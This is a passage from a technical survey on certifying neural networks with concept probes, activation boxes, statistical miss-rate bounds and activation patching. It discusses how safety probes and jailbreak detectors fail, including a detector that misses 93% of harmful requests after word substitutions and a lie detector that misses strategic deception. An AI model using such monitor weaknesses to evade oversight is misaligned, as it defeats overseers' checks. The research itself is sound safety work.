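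Verifying the classifier and CLIP's image encoder together would take a great deal of computation, so Mangal and colleagues learned an affine map that approximates CLIP's vector for an image from the classifier's activation h for the same image. The map is r(h) = Mh + d, where M is a matrix and d is a constant vector. With this map, every part of the specification depends on the image only through h. By their Theorem 1, the specification holds for all images in B exactly when it holds for all the activations those images produce. This is because both basic statements have the same truth value whether they are evaluated on the image or on its activation, and combining them with "and", "or" and "not" preserves this agreement. The verifier therefore only has to check the *head*, the part of the network after h.

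A comparison between concepts then reduces to an activation bound. Let q1 and q2 be the caption averages for wheels and ears, scaled to length 1. Wheels are stronger when

r(h)·q1 / |r(h)| > r(h)·q2 / |r(h)|.

The length |r(h)| cancels, which leaves (Mh + d)·(q1 − q2) > 0. This is a lower bound on the score along the single direction Mᵀ(q1 − q2), where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The proof concerns that direction, but calling it "wheels rather than ears" is justified only as far as CLIP and the affine map are accurate.

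Mangal and colleagues tried this on ResNet18, an image classifier with 96.7% accuracy on the ten classes of the RIVAL10 dataset. On test images, the affine map had an R² of 0.786, so it reproduced about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. To check rep against human judgement, they used the dataset's annotations to list 522 comparisons that ought to hold, such as wheels > wings for trucks. They then counted how often images of each class satisfied them. The rates for trucks were consistently high except in comparisons involving text. They attempted proofs only for comparisons that held on more than 95% of training images.

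Good average agreement still allows failures on particular images. ResNet18 mistook one photograph of a plane for a ship, while CLIP recognised the plane. But when the affine map carried ResNet18's activation into CLIP's space, CLIP's classification rule also gave "ship", so the mapped vector reproduced ResNet18's mistake. This is awkward for a specification meant to check whether a classifier decides for the right reasons, because the measure of those reasons can share the classifier's errors. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is "sound only with respect to" the interpretation that rep gives the concept names.

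Mangal and colleagues then looked for violations in boxes around the activations of images that ResNet18 assigned to one class. The solver took seconds and found many violations. For trucks and cars, every specification held only in boxes that contained a single image. The researchers often traced the violations to meaningless points in the boxes.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, criticise the reliance on CLIP because captions can be ambiguous and CLIP may not distinguish terms for similar shapes, such as "circle" and "octagon". They also note that rep uses only one layer, whereas simple visual concepts may be clearest in earlier layers and fade later. They propose training a linear probe for each concept at a suitable layer, then searching near a real photograph for an image that violates a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". Failing to find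 a violation does not prove that the rule holds, and an apparent violation may be due to an error in the probe. For example, a small change might turn the sign grey while the probe still classifies it as red.

The problem of fading concepts had already come up in practice. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and outputs where a car should drive next. They wanted to prove that the output never points far to the left when the road bends right. Nobody can write "the road bends right" as constraints on pixels, so they trained a second classifier to detect right bends from activations near the output, and checked all activations in a box that the classifier labelled as right bends. They proved this property, but not the stronger one that the output never points straight ahead.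 For traffic in neighbouring lanes, the concept classifier did little better than chance, so they could not state that condition reliably.

The proof doesn't cover bends that the concept classifier misses. Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows the concept but the classifier fails to detect it, and conclude that the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. γ is a share of all images, so if right bends appear in 10% of images and γ is 2%, the guarantee holds with probability 98% but excludes one in five images with a right bend.

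### Stable predictions and correct predictions

Some certificates make no mention of a concept. They guarantee that a prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, certified this for a safety head, a small classifier that flags harmful text before a language model responds. The head reads the text's embeddings u_1, u_2, …, which are vectors standing for successive words, and updates a state x after each one:

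x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t.

The final score is a linear function of the state and the last embedding. Suppose every entry of every embedding can shift by up to δ. The verifier computes r_t, half the width of the range of states that these shifts can produce. When the state and the embeddings are single numbers, r_t = |A| r_{t−1} + |B| δ. With A = 0.5, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the half-width goes from 0.01 to 0.015 to 0.0175 and never exceeds 0.02. With A = 1.1, the half-width passes 44 after 64 words, which is too wide to give a useful bound on the score.

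For matrices, Thapliyal uses the norm ‖A‖∞, the largest sum of absolute values in any row. If ‖A‖∞ is below 1, the half-width never exceeds δ‖B‖∞/(1 − ‖A‖∞), however long the text. This condition isn't necessary, although Thapliyal says it is. A two-by-two matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 2 in the upper right corner has norm 2, yet the effect of any shift disappears after two steps.

A text is certified if the whole range of possible final scores lies on the correct side of zero. Penalising norms above 1 during training raised the certified share of correctly classified comments from 41% to 59% at δ = 0.0001. Dropping a letter from a word usually moves its embedding further than this δ, so the certificates do not cover ordinary typing errors.

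In this experiment, Thapliyal knew the labels and could require the stable answer to be correct. For a new text without a label, the same calculation shows only that nearby embeddings get the same answer. If the head confidently classifies a sarcastic insult as harmless, the certificate guarantees that it will also classify all nearby embeddings as harmless. A score far from the cutoff makes a prediction easier to certify, even if the prediction is wrong.

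Thapliyal also built a larger head to detect jailbreaks, but the proof does not cover it. This head flagged 56% of a set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects such as security and chemistry. It also missed 93% of directly worded harmful requests after an attacker who could see only its scores replaced up to ten words in each.

A simple linear probe on the average of a prompt's embeddings did better, with an AUC of 1.0 on all three benchmarks Thapliyal used. The reasoning behind the closed form for boxes also gives this probe a formal guarantee, although Thapliyal argues that a probe can't offer one and that the recurrent head therefore still has an advantage. If no entry of any embedding shifts by more than δ, no entry of their average does either, so the probe's score changes by at most δ Σ|w_i|. Any prompt whose score is further than this from the cutoff has a certificate, with no condition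 on a matrix A.

### Input regions and activation boxes

A proof over a region of activations guarantees nothing about a real input whose activation falls outside that region. The region may also include points that no input produces. These make the proof harder to obtain but do not weaken it if it succeeds.

Starting from a region of inputs avoids missing points, because the ranges the verifier computes through the network include every activation those inputs can produce. This takes more computation and gives looser ranges, since approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer. A large input region also contains meaningless points. When Cheng and colleagues allowed every possible combination of pixel values, the verifier always found counterexamples, but these were images without texture, unlike anything a car's camera would record.

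Small neighbourhoods around real photographs exclude most such images, but they contain little beyond the photographs themselves. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured the distance between images of the same handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset, defined as the largest difference at any pixel. For each digit, even the closest pair was considerably more than 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 round of an annual verification competition. Proofs at that radius around every training image would therefore have covered none of the test images.

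Casadio and colleagues measured the same trade-off for text, using classifiers that took sentence embeddings as input. They wanted to guarantee that a chatbot recognises every way of asking whether it is human, or every medical question. They used a verifier called ERAN to try to prove this for several kinds of region, and counted how many automatically generated rephrasings fell inside the regions. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for questions about being human and the second is for medical questions. The last column counts rephrasings in all the regions, including regions where the proof failed.

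| Regions | Regions proved | Rephrasings inside |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny cube around each sentence (half-width 0.005) | 89% / 98% | 2% / 0.1% |
| Larger cube around each sentence (half-width 0.05) | 0% / 5% | 38% / 28% |
| Box around each sentence and its variants | 2% / 50% | 48% / 29% |
| One box around the whole class | 0% / 0% | 51% / 37% |

Almost all the proofs about tiny cubes succeeded, but the cubes for medical questions contained only 10 of 11,209 rephrasings. The boxes around each sentence and its variants were the best compromise, and a more exact verifier, Marabou, raised their success rates to 12% and 62%. The comparison somewhat favours these boxes, because some of the same methods generated both the variants used to build them and the rephrasings used to test them.

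A larger region is also more likely to include sentences with a different meaning. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a language model was asked to rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, and it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence's embedding lies in a verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly label it as a question about being human.

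To deal with points the box misses, Cheng and colleagues monitor the network in use. They build the box from training activations, prove the property inside it, and raise a warning whenever a new activation falls outside. The warnings show where the proof doesn't apply, but the method works only if they are rare. A monitor using the single Llama box would have raised a warning for 77% of the held-out harmful texts. To reduce the empty space inside the box, Cheng and colleagues also limited the differences between neighbouring entries, which removes some of the box's corners.

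Geng and colleagues found a compromise between input regions and activation boxes. They defined a region as all the images that switch a chosen set of neurons on and another set off. For the digit 1, they chose neurons that were in the same state for at least 99% of training images. They proved that the network classifies every possible image with this pattern as a 1. The pattern covered 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit, or 84%, and no test image of another digit had it. A looser pattern, using only neurons that were in the same state for all the training images, covered 1,124 of the 1,135 test images. It also included eight images of other digits, and the verifier found images with that pattern that the network misclassified.

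## Measuring how well the direction reads the concept

A proof can establish which scores are possible in a region, but whether a low score means the concept is absent is an empirical question. The easiest way to investigate it is to collect inputs, have people label them, and count the probe's errors. How informative the errors are depends on where the inputs came from and what else varied with the concept.

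### What accuracy leaves open

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One baseline is a rule that always gives the most common answer. If 87.8% of comments are harmless, this rule labels every comment harmless, so it is 87.8% accurate but misses every toxic one. Another baseline is a probe trained on the same network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still preserve much of the input, and probes can extract a lot of information from them. Researchers also compare probes with human labellers, or with a model built for the task, to see how much the probes could improve.

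Accuracy on the training examples doesn't show how well a direction reads the concept, because activations have so many entries. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can split d + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. A linear probe on Llama's 4,096 entries could therefore fit 4,000 texts perfectly even if their labels were random.

New examples from the same collection are a better test, but they share its incidental features. If all the toxic comments came from one forum, a probe that detects the forum's slang will pass. Data from another source is a harder test, and the results vary. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect attempts to misuse Google's language model for cyberattacks. Existing designs failed to generalise from short inputs to long ones. New designs handled long inputs,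 but broad generalisation also required training on varied data. By contrast, the probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which flag conversations that might lead to significant harm, were trained only on synthetic text and still worked well on varied real-world data.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can reach high accuracy by learning the task itself, relying little on what the network has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure this effect with *selectivity*, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a *control task*. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from its activation in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word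 occurred, so "dog" might always be tag 17. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its activation and memorising the tag.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

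The large neural network was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe, but it could also memorise random tags for most words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer.

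*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that the control task is unnaturally simple and rewards pure memorisation. The task always gives "love" the same tag, for example, though the word can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, which increases with both the probe's complexity and its errors.

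These disputes matter less for a verified bound than for linguistics. The verifier bounds one weighted sum, so only this direction's accuracy at the limit c counts. A more powerful probe's success on the same activations doesn't strengthen the certificate. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* adds that a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing, and sometimes the choice of labels causes the failure. In Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, linear probes failed to recover whether each square was black, white or empty. They succeeded once Neel Nanda relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

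Random labels test only for memorisation. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property, but a probe can also achieve it by detecting a correlated property. In the earlier toy data, rude wording (s) and hostile meaning (t) always coincided, so a probe that detects rude wording predicts hostility perfectly. On random labels for new comments, it would be right about half the time. This gives it a selectivity of about 50 points, the most a balanced yes-or-no task normally allows, even though it misses every sarcastic insult because the wording isn't rude.

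A control can test for a specific correlate that researchers suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success from position alone. To test this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average AUC difference of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore doesn't explain their success, although some other correlate might.

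### Pairs that differ only in the concept

Joshi and colleagues point out that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases in which one changes and the other doesn't. Experimenters can write such cases as pairs. For example, "Thanks, that was really helpful" is friendly after good advice and sarcastic after bad advice. A probe that responds only to rude wording will give both versions nearly the same score. Pairs can also hold the concept fixed and change a suspected correlate, for example by adding a quoted insult to a news report, in which case the score should hardly change.

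For an upper bound, the toxic version of each pair has to score above the limit, not just above its partner. If the toxic version scores 2.4 and its partner scores 1.1, the probe has ranked them correctly, but the toxic version still falls below a limit of 2.8 and is missed.

Contrast pairs can introduce their own correlates, because the person building them may change more than intended. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi examined three methods meant to warn of harmful text or actions before a model produces them. One method used the difference between a fine-tuned coding model and its base model as a direction. They tested whether the readings anticipated the action or only reflected the prompt or the contrast used to construct the direction. For all three methods, the results did not show that the readings anticipated the action.

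Yetman is less troubled by such failures. He argues that probes for truth that fail on negated statements have found a shortcut, as neural networks often do. A successful probe still shows that the activations carry correlational information about the concept. This is a fair defence of probing as research, but an upper bound needs the correlation to hold for the inputs in R.

### Accurate probes that had learned the background

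Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how much accurate image probes depend on correlates. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, such as buildings, dogs and cars, from a dataset that marks which pixels belong to each object. For each kind, they trained a linear probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without, then tested it on 100 of each. The direction such a probe learns is called a *concept activation vector*. Every probe classified all 100 of its training pictures correctly.

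Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then ran each probe over further pictures without the object until they had 50 false alarms, and trained a second probe with those as its positive examples. No picture in the second probe's training set contained the object. On the original test, the second probes still averaged 74%, against 81% for the first. The directions of the first and second probes had an average cosine of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the directions for sinks and toilets, which often appear together, had a cosine of 0.44. The researchers conclude that much of the first probes' accuracy comes from correlates such as typical backgrounds.

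This experiment can't establish the conclusion on its own, because the first probe's scores determined the second probe's training examples. All the false alarms score above the first probe's cutoff, and all the negative training pictures score below it. The first direction therefore already separates the second training set perfectly, and a new probe will probably be close to it. This could happen even if random noise, rather than a correlate, had caused the false alarms.

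Altering the test pictures gives more direct evidence. The researchers replaced the backgrounds with random images that did not contain the object, and called the resulting accuracy *hard accuracy*. The standard probes' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. Guessing would give 50%. Part of the drop may come from ResNet50 itself handling these pictures badly, since cut-out objects on unrelated backgrounds are unusual. But visualisations also suggested that the probes responded to the background. The probe for cars responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for buildings often responded to an upper corner of the picture, possibly as a way of detecting sky.

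The probe's output is a sum over positions in the picture, so the researchers could split it into one contribution per position, dividing the constant b evenly. Their second measure, the *segmentation score*, is the share of the positive contributions that falls on the object. For the standard probes it was 16%. A probe with evenly spread contributions would score whatever share of the picture the object fills, so 16% is poor for a building that fills half the picture but good for a small bottle.

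The third measure, *augmentation robustness*, uses changes that leave the object in place, such as mirroring the picture or replacing its background. If a change moves the activation by Δh, and w has length 1, the robustness is

1 − the average of |w·Δh| / |Δh|.

The measure equals 1 if the changes never move the activation along w. Almost any direction scores close to 1 when activations have many entries, so the standard probes' 0.94 for replaced backgrounds is less reassuring than it seems next to a hard accuracy of 55%. In 100,000 dimensions, a random direction would average about 0.997, so a score of 0.94 would mean that replacing backgrounds moved the activation along w far more than chance predicts.

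Hard accuracy rose to 60.7%, the highest in the comparison, when the probes were trained to match the object's outline and used the same weights at every position in the picture. Together these changes lowered ordinary accuracy to 72.8%, so someone choosing a probe by ordinary accuracy alone would have rejected this one.

### From average accuracy to a limit on the region

Even a trustworthy accuracy figure is an average over many inputs, and the certificate concerns only those in R. A short calculation connects the two. Fix a source of inputs, such as all comments posted to a website, and let

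m = P(the concept is present and the score is at or below c).

This is the share of all inputs that are misses. (Cheng and colleagues' γ, from their work on road bends, is the same kind of quantity.) When the bound holds throughout R, every input there with the concept present is a miss, so the probability that a random input lies in R and has the concept is at most m. Dividing by P(R), the probability that a random input lies in R at all, gives

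P(concept | R) ≤ m / P(R).

This formula doesn't include false alarms, but a lower bound uses them in place of misses. If f is the joint probability that the concept is absent and the score is above c, then P(no concept | R) ≤ f / P(R) whenever the score is above c throughout R.

Ordinary test results don't give m directly, because experimenters usually test on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If 5% of all comments are toxic, and 2% of those toxic comments score at or below c, then m is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1% of all comments.

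The most direct way to estimate m is to draw inputs at random, label them and count the misses. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, face a similar problem, estimating how often a model gives harmful responses to a fixed prompt, and review a standard method for it, the Clopper–Pearson interval. If the true miss probability were m, then n independent draws would contain no misses with probability (1 − m)^n. After a sample with no misses, the 95% upper limit is the value of m that makes this probability 5%:

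m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 3,000 draws this is 0.0998%, or just under 0.1%. (The version that Nazeri and colleagues give divides the 5% between an upper and a lower limit, and yields 0.12%.)

| Share of inputs in R | Limit on P(concept \| R) after 3,000 draws with no misses | Draws with no misses needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 10% | about 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | about 300,000 |

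A limit of 1% could be useful, but one of 99.8% has no practical use because nearly every input in the region could still be toxic.

The calculation assumes that the experimenters fixed c before drawing the sample. If they set c just below the score of the lowest-scoring toxic comment in the sample, as Kezins and colleagues did when they lowered BERT's threshold, the sample will contain no misses by construction. The calculation also assumes that the labels are correct. If the labellers overlook the same sarcastic insults as the probe, the calculation won't count those misses.

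About 300 of the 3,000 draws should fall in a region that holds 10% of inputs, and none of those 300 had the concept, since none of the draws was a miss. The same formula with n = 300 therefore gives a limit of 1% without the proof. The proof helps when there are many regions, or when someone chooses a region after the sampling is over. One estimate of m then covers every region where the bound holds, whereas direct checking would need a new set of labels for each.

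A proof can also help when the concept is rare. Suppose that 1% of comments are toxic, and that 3,000 comments drawn at random from all toxic comments all score above c. Then at most about 0.1% of toxic comments are misses, so m is at most about 0.001%, and the limit for a region holding 0.1% of inputs falls from 99.8% to 1%. The sample must be random because collections built from user reports or keyword searches contain mostly obvious toxic comments, which a probe is least likely to miss.

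### Tiny regions and changed inputs

Many certificates cover a tiny ball around one input, where the score can barely change. A random input has almost no chance of falling inside such a ball, so m / P(R) is enormous unless m is zero. A probe with 99.9% average accuracy could therefore be wrong throughout the ball. Even taken together, the tiny cubes that Casadio and colleagues drew around medical questions contained only about 0.09% of the rephrasings, so a probe with a miss rate of 0.1% could miss every rephrasing inside them.

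A person can check a small ball around a photograph by looking at the photograph. If it contains no wheels, and changes too small to see can't add any, then no picture in the ball contains wheels. This argument is sound, but it uses neither the probe nor the bound.

The estimate of m also depends on the source of the inputs. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in the sample, m can grow by at most a factor of k. With k = 10, a limit of 0.1% becomes 1%, and the limit for a region holding 10% of the new inputs rises from 1% to 10%. No such k exists for inputs that could never have appeared in the sample, so the sample gives no guarantee about them. This applies to Kramár and colleagues' long inputs if the sample contained only short ones. An attacker who searches for low-scoring toxic comments also changes the source, deliberately making misses more common.

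### Reading without causing

None of these calculations requires the model to use the direction. When the concept is a property of the input, a probe can be judged by how accurately it reads that property, whether or not the model uses the direction. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* gives separate measures of success for using a direction to detect a behaviour, steer it and silence it. The measure for detection is AUC.

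Recent experiments on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently, show that a direction can be good for detection but not for control. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction separated fake from real with an AUC of 1.000, while the direction that changed the model's behaviour reached only about 0.7 as a detector. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that adjusting activations along directions that were useful for detecting hallucinations corrected 0% of them. These failures of control don't make the directions less accurate as detectors.

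The strongest recent case for judging methods by results is the pragmatic position that Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) also urges researchers to try the simplest methods first, including probes. A companion post from Google DeepMind recommends probes as a first layer of monitoring because they need little compute. Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no compute. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* performed comparably to medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the compute.

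The inequality supports this case for monitoring. Someone running a monitor cares about m itself, since a miss rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 misses per million messages, and a second check may catch some of them. A certificate for R needs m divided by P(R), which can be a thousand times larger. The companion post draws a similar distinction. It describes interpretability as "weak at being complete or precise" and argues for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", which means looking for evidence of particular misbehaviour rather than trying to prove that a model is safe. An upper bound on toxicity throughout R is an attempt at exoneration, so the pragmatic case for probes doesn't automatically extend to it.

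Another advantage of thermometers over probes is that physicists know why mercury rises and falls, so they can predict under what conditions a mercury thermometer will fail. For example, it will not work below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, no matter how many accurate readings it has given at higher temperatures. Researchers seldom know in comparable detail why a probe's score follows a concept, so they have little basis for predicting where it will stop doing so.

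"A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" warns about a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but fail on strategic deception. Suppose the detector misses no lies in 3,000 benchmark transcripts, which puts m, the share of transcripts with a missed lie, below 0.1%. If 1% of transcripts in real use contain a strategic lie, and all of these score below c, the true m is at least 1%. For a region holding 10% of real transcripts, the experimenters would report that at most 1% contain a lie, when the true share could be 10%.

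## Testing whether the model uses the direction

To certify a model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses, experimenters need interventional evidence that the network uses the score. They can replace a whole activation, or only its component along the direction, and check whether the result matches what a hypothesis about how the network computes its answer predicts.

### Patching a whole activation

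Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs of the model:

1. **Clean run.** The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".
3. **Patched run.** The model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with the saved one from the clean run.

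If the answer moves towards "Paris", the patched activation affects which city the model names. The experimenter repeats the third run for other layers and word positions.

Activation patching tests only the effect of what differs between the two prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that distinguish the two people, but not components that make the answer a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. Testing a toxicity direction therefore needs prompt pairs that differ in toxicity and little else, like those used to test probes.

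Some experimenters corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for its key words instead of replacing the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in the language model GPT-2 XL. With noise, the patching effect peaked clearly around layer 16, where it was two to five times as large as with replaced words. Replacing words produced no obvious peak there. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states it doesn't normally enter, and they recommend replacing words.

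### Measuring the effect

A language model assigns every possible next word a number called a *logit*, then converts the logits into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the logit difference, LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"), and rescaling it:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Suppose LD is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that raises LD to −2 has a recovery of 2/8, or 0.25, and one that raises it to 0 has a recovery of 0.5. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Paris" would be 2% in the corrupted run, 12% after the weaker patch and 50% after the stronger one. Measuring by probability therefore makes the rise in LD from −2 to 0 look almost four times as important as the equal rise from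 −4 to −2.

The logit difference can also mislead. A patch that destroyed all the model's information about both cities would bring LD to about 0, which counts as 50% recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits for this reason. They also warn that counting correct answers can hide partial effects, since neither patch in the example makes "Paris" the more likely answer. They consider such counts better for confirming a hypothesis than for exploring. Certifying that a model never refuses in a region will eventually require counting refusals, because a model that is less inclined to refuse may still do so.

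### Which way to patch

*Denoising* copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. If the model refuses in the clean run, denoising is the upward patch from the earlier toy networks and tests a lower bound, while noising is the downward patch and tests an upper bound.

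*PatchLens* (2026), an explanation of patching for non-experts, treats an unchanged output after denoising as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The toy network that computes the minimum is a counterexample, because patching h1 upward did not change the output even though refusal depends on h1.

A component can also pass the sufficiency test just because it is close to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already includes the results of the earlier steps. Similarly, a direction in the last layer that directly raises the logits of refusal phrases will pass easily, but we learn little more from bounding it than from bounding the output.

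Backup components complicate tests of necessity. When researchers disable some components, others partly compensate, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. This hides the original component's importance from anyone mapping a circuit. It also makes an upper bound unreliable, because the behaviour can continue while the score is low.

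### Swapping only the component along a direction

Patching a whole activation replaces everything the layer has computed, so it can't show which direction mattered. An *interchange intervention* along one direction replaces only the score. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

The base is the run that the experimenter changes, and the source is the run that supplies the new score. The formula replaces the base activation's score with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to study grammar.

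A tiny network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows how this works. It receives two inputs, p and q, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should output "true" only if both are true. Its activation has two entries,

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and it outputs "true" when h1 + h2 is above 1.8. (The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the activation is the input rotated by 20°.)

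| Input (p, q) | Activation (h1, h2) | h1 + h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | false |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | false |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | 1.28 | false |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |

Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Along v = (0.94, 0.34), the base scores 0 and the source scores 1, so

h′ = (−0.34, 0.94) + 1 × (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28).

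The sum is 1.88 and the output becomes "true", as it would if p had changed from 0 to 1. If we swap the first entry instead, the activation becomes (0.60, 0.94), the sum is 1.54, and the output stays "false".

Swapping h1 doesn't have the same effect as changing p, because h1 also depends on q. A probe on h1 would not have revealed this difference. The value of h1 is at least 0.60 whenever p is true and at most 0 whenever p is false, so a cutoff of 0.3 identifies p perfectly.

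In this example, a real input produces the patched activation. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that interventions on larger models often create activations unlike any natural ones, which can make an intervention succeed for the wrong reason.

### Comparing the network with a causal model

Experimenters judge whether a swap had the right effect by comparing the result with the prediction of a *causal model*, a small program with named variables that represents their hypothesis about the network. For the tiny network, the program sets V1 = p and V2 = q, then outputs V1 AND V2. Replacing the base's V1 with the source's V1 gives (the source's p) AND (the base's q).

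Such a program is a *causal abstraction* of the network if it correctly describes the network under interventions. Whether it does depends on an *alignment*, which has two parts. The first assigns each variable a part of the network. Here, V1 is assigned the component along (0.94, 0.34), and V2 the component along the perpendicular direction (−0.34, 0.94). The second is a map, τ, from values in the network to values of the variables. Here, τ maps a score of 1 to "true" and 0 to "false".

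Write L for the network, H for the causal model and i for an intervention. The condition for a *constructive abstraction* is

τ(L_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x)) for every input x and every intervention i.

The left side intervenes on the network and translates the result. The right side translates the input and the intervention, then runs the causal model. The two must always agree.

"Every intervention" has a restricted meaning here, because Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, construct τ for intermediate variables only at values that some input produces. A score of 0.5 has no translation in the tiny network, so the condition doesn't cover setting the score to 0.5. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats the version restricted to swaps between actual runs as a separate, weaker relation.

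For a small enough network, a computer can check every swap. In their paper on the theory, Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. Their causal model checks whether the shapes in each pair match, then compares the two answers. Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, and therefore 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources. The network and the causal model agreed on all of them. A language model has far too many possible prompts to check this way.

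### Interchange intervention accuracy

For larger models, experimenters test a sample of swaps and report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA):

IIA = (swaps where the network's output matches the causal model's) / (swaps tested).

The table compares two candidate locations for V1 in the tiny network on six pairs of inputs.

| Base | Source | Prediction | Swapping along v | Swapping h1 |
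|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | false | false | false |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | true | true | true |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | true | true | **false** |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | false | false | false |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | true | true | true |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | false | false | false |

The direction v matches all six predictions, for an IIA of 100%, while the entry h1 matches five, for an IIA of 83%. Over all 16 possible pairs, the IIA is still 100% for v and is 15/16, or 94%, for h1.

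An IIA, like a probe's accuracy, needs a baseline. The causal model predicts "false" for 12 of the 16 pairs, so a network that always output "false" would have an IIA of 75%. The IIA of 94% at the wrong location should be compared with that figure.

### Learning the direction from interventions

In the tiny network, we could calculate v from the weights. For a large model, *distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns it from the outcomes of swaps. One training step works as follows:

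1. Choose a base and a source, and use the causal model to find the correct answer, c, after the swap.
2. Make the same swap in the network along the current direction, and record the probability that the network gives to c.
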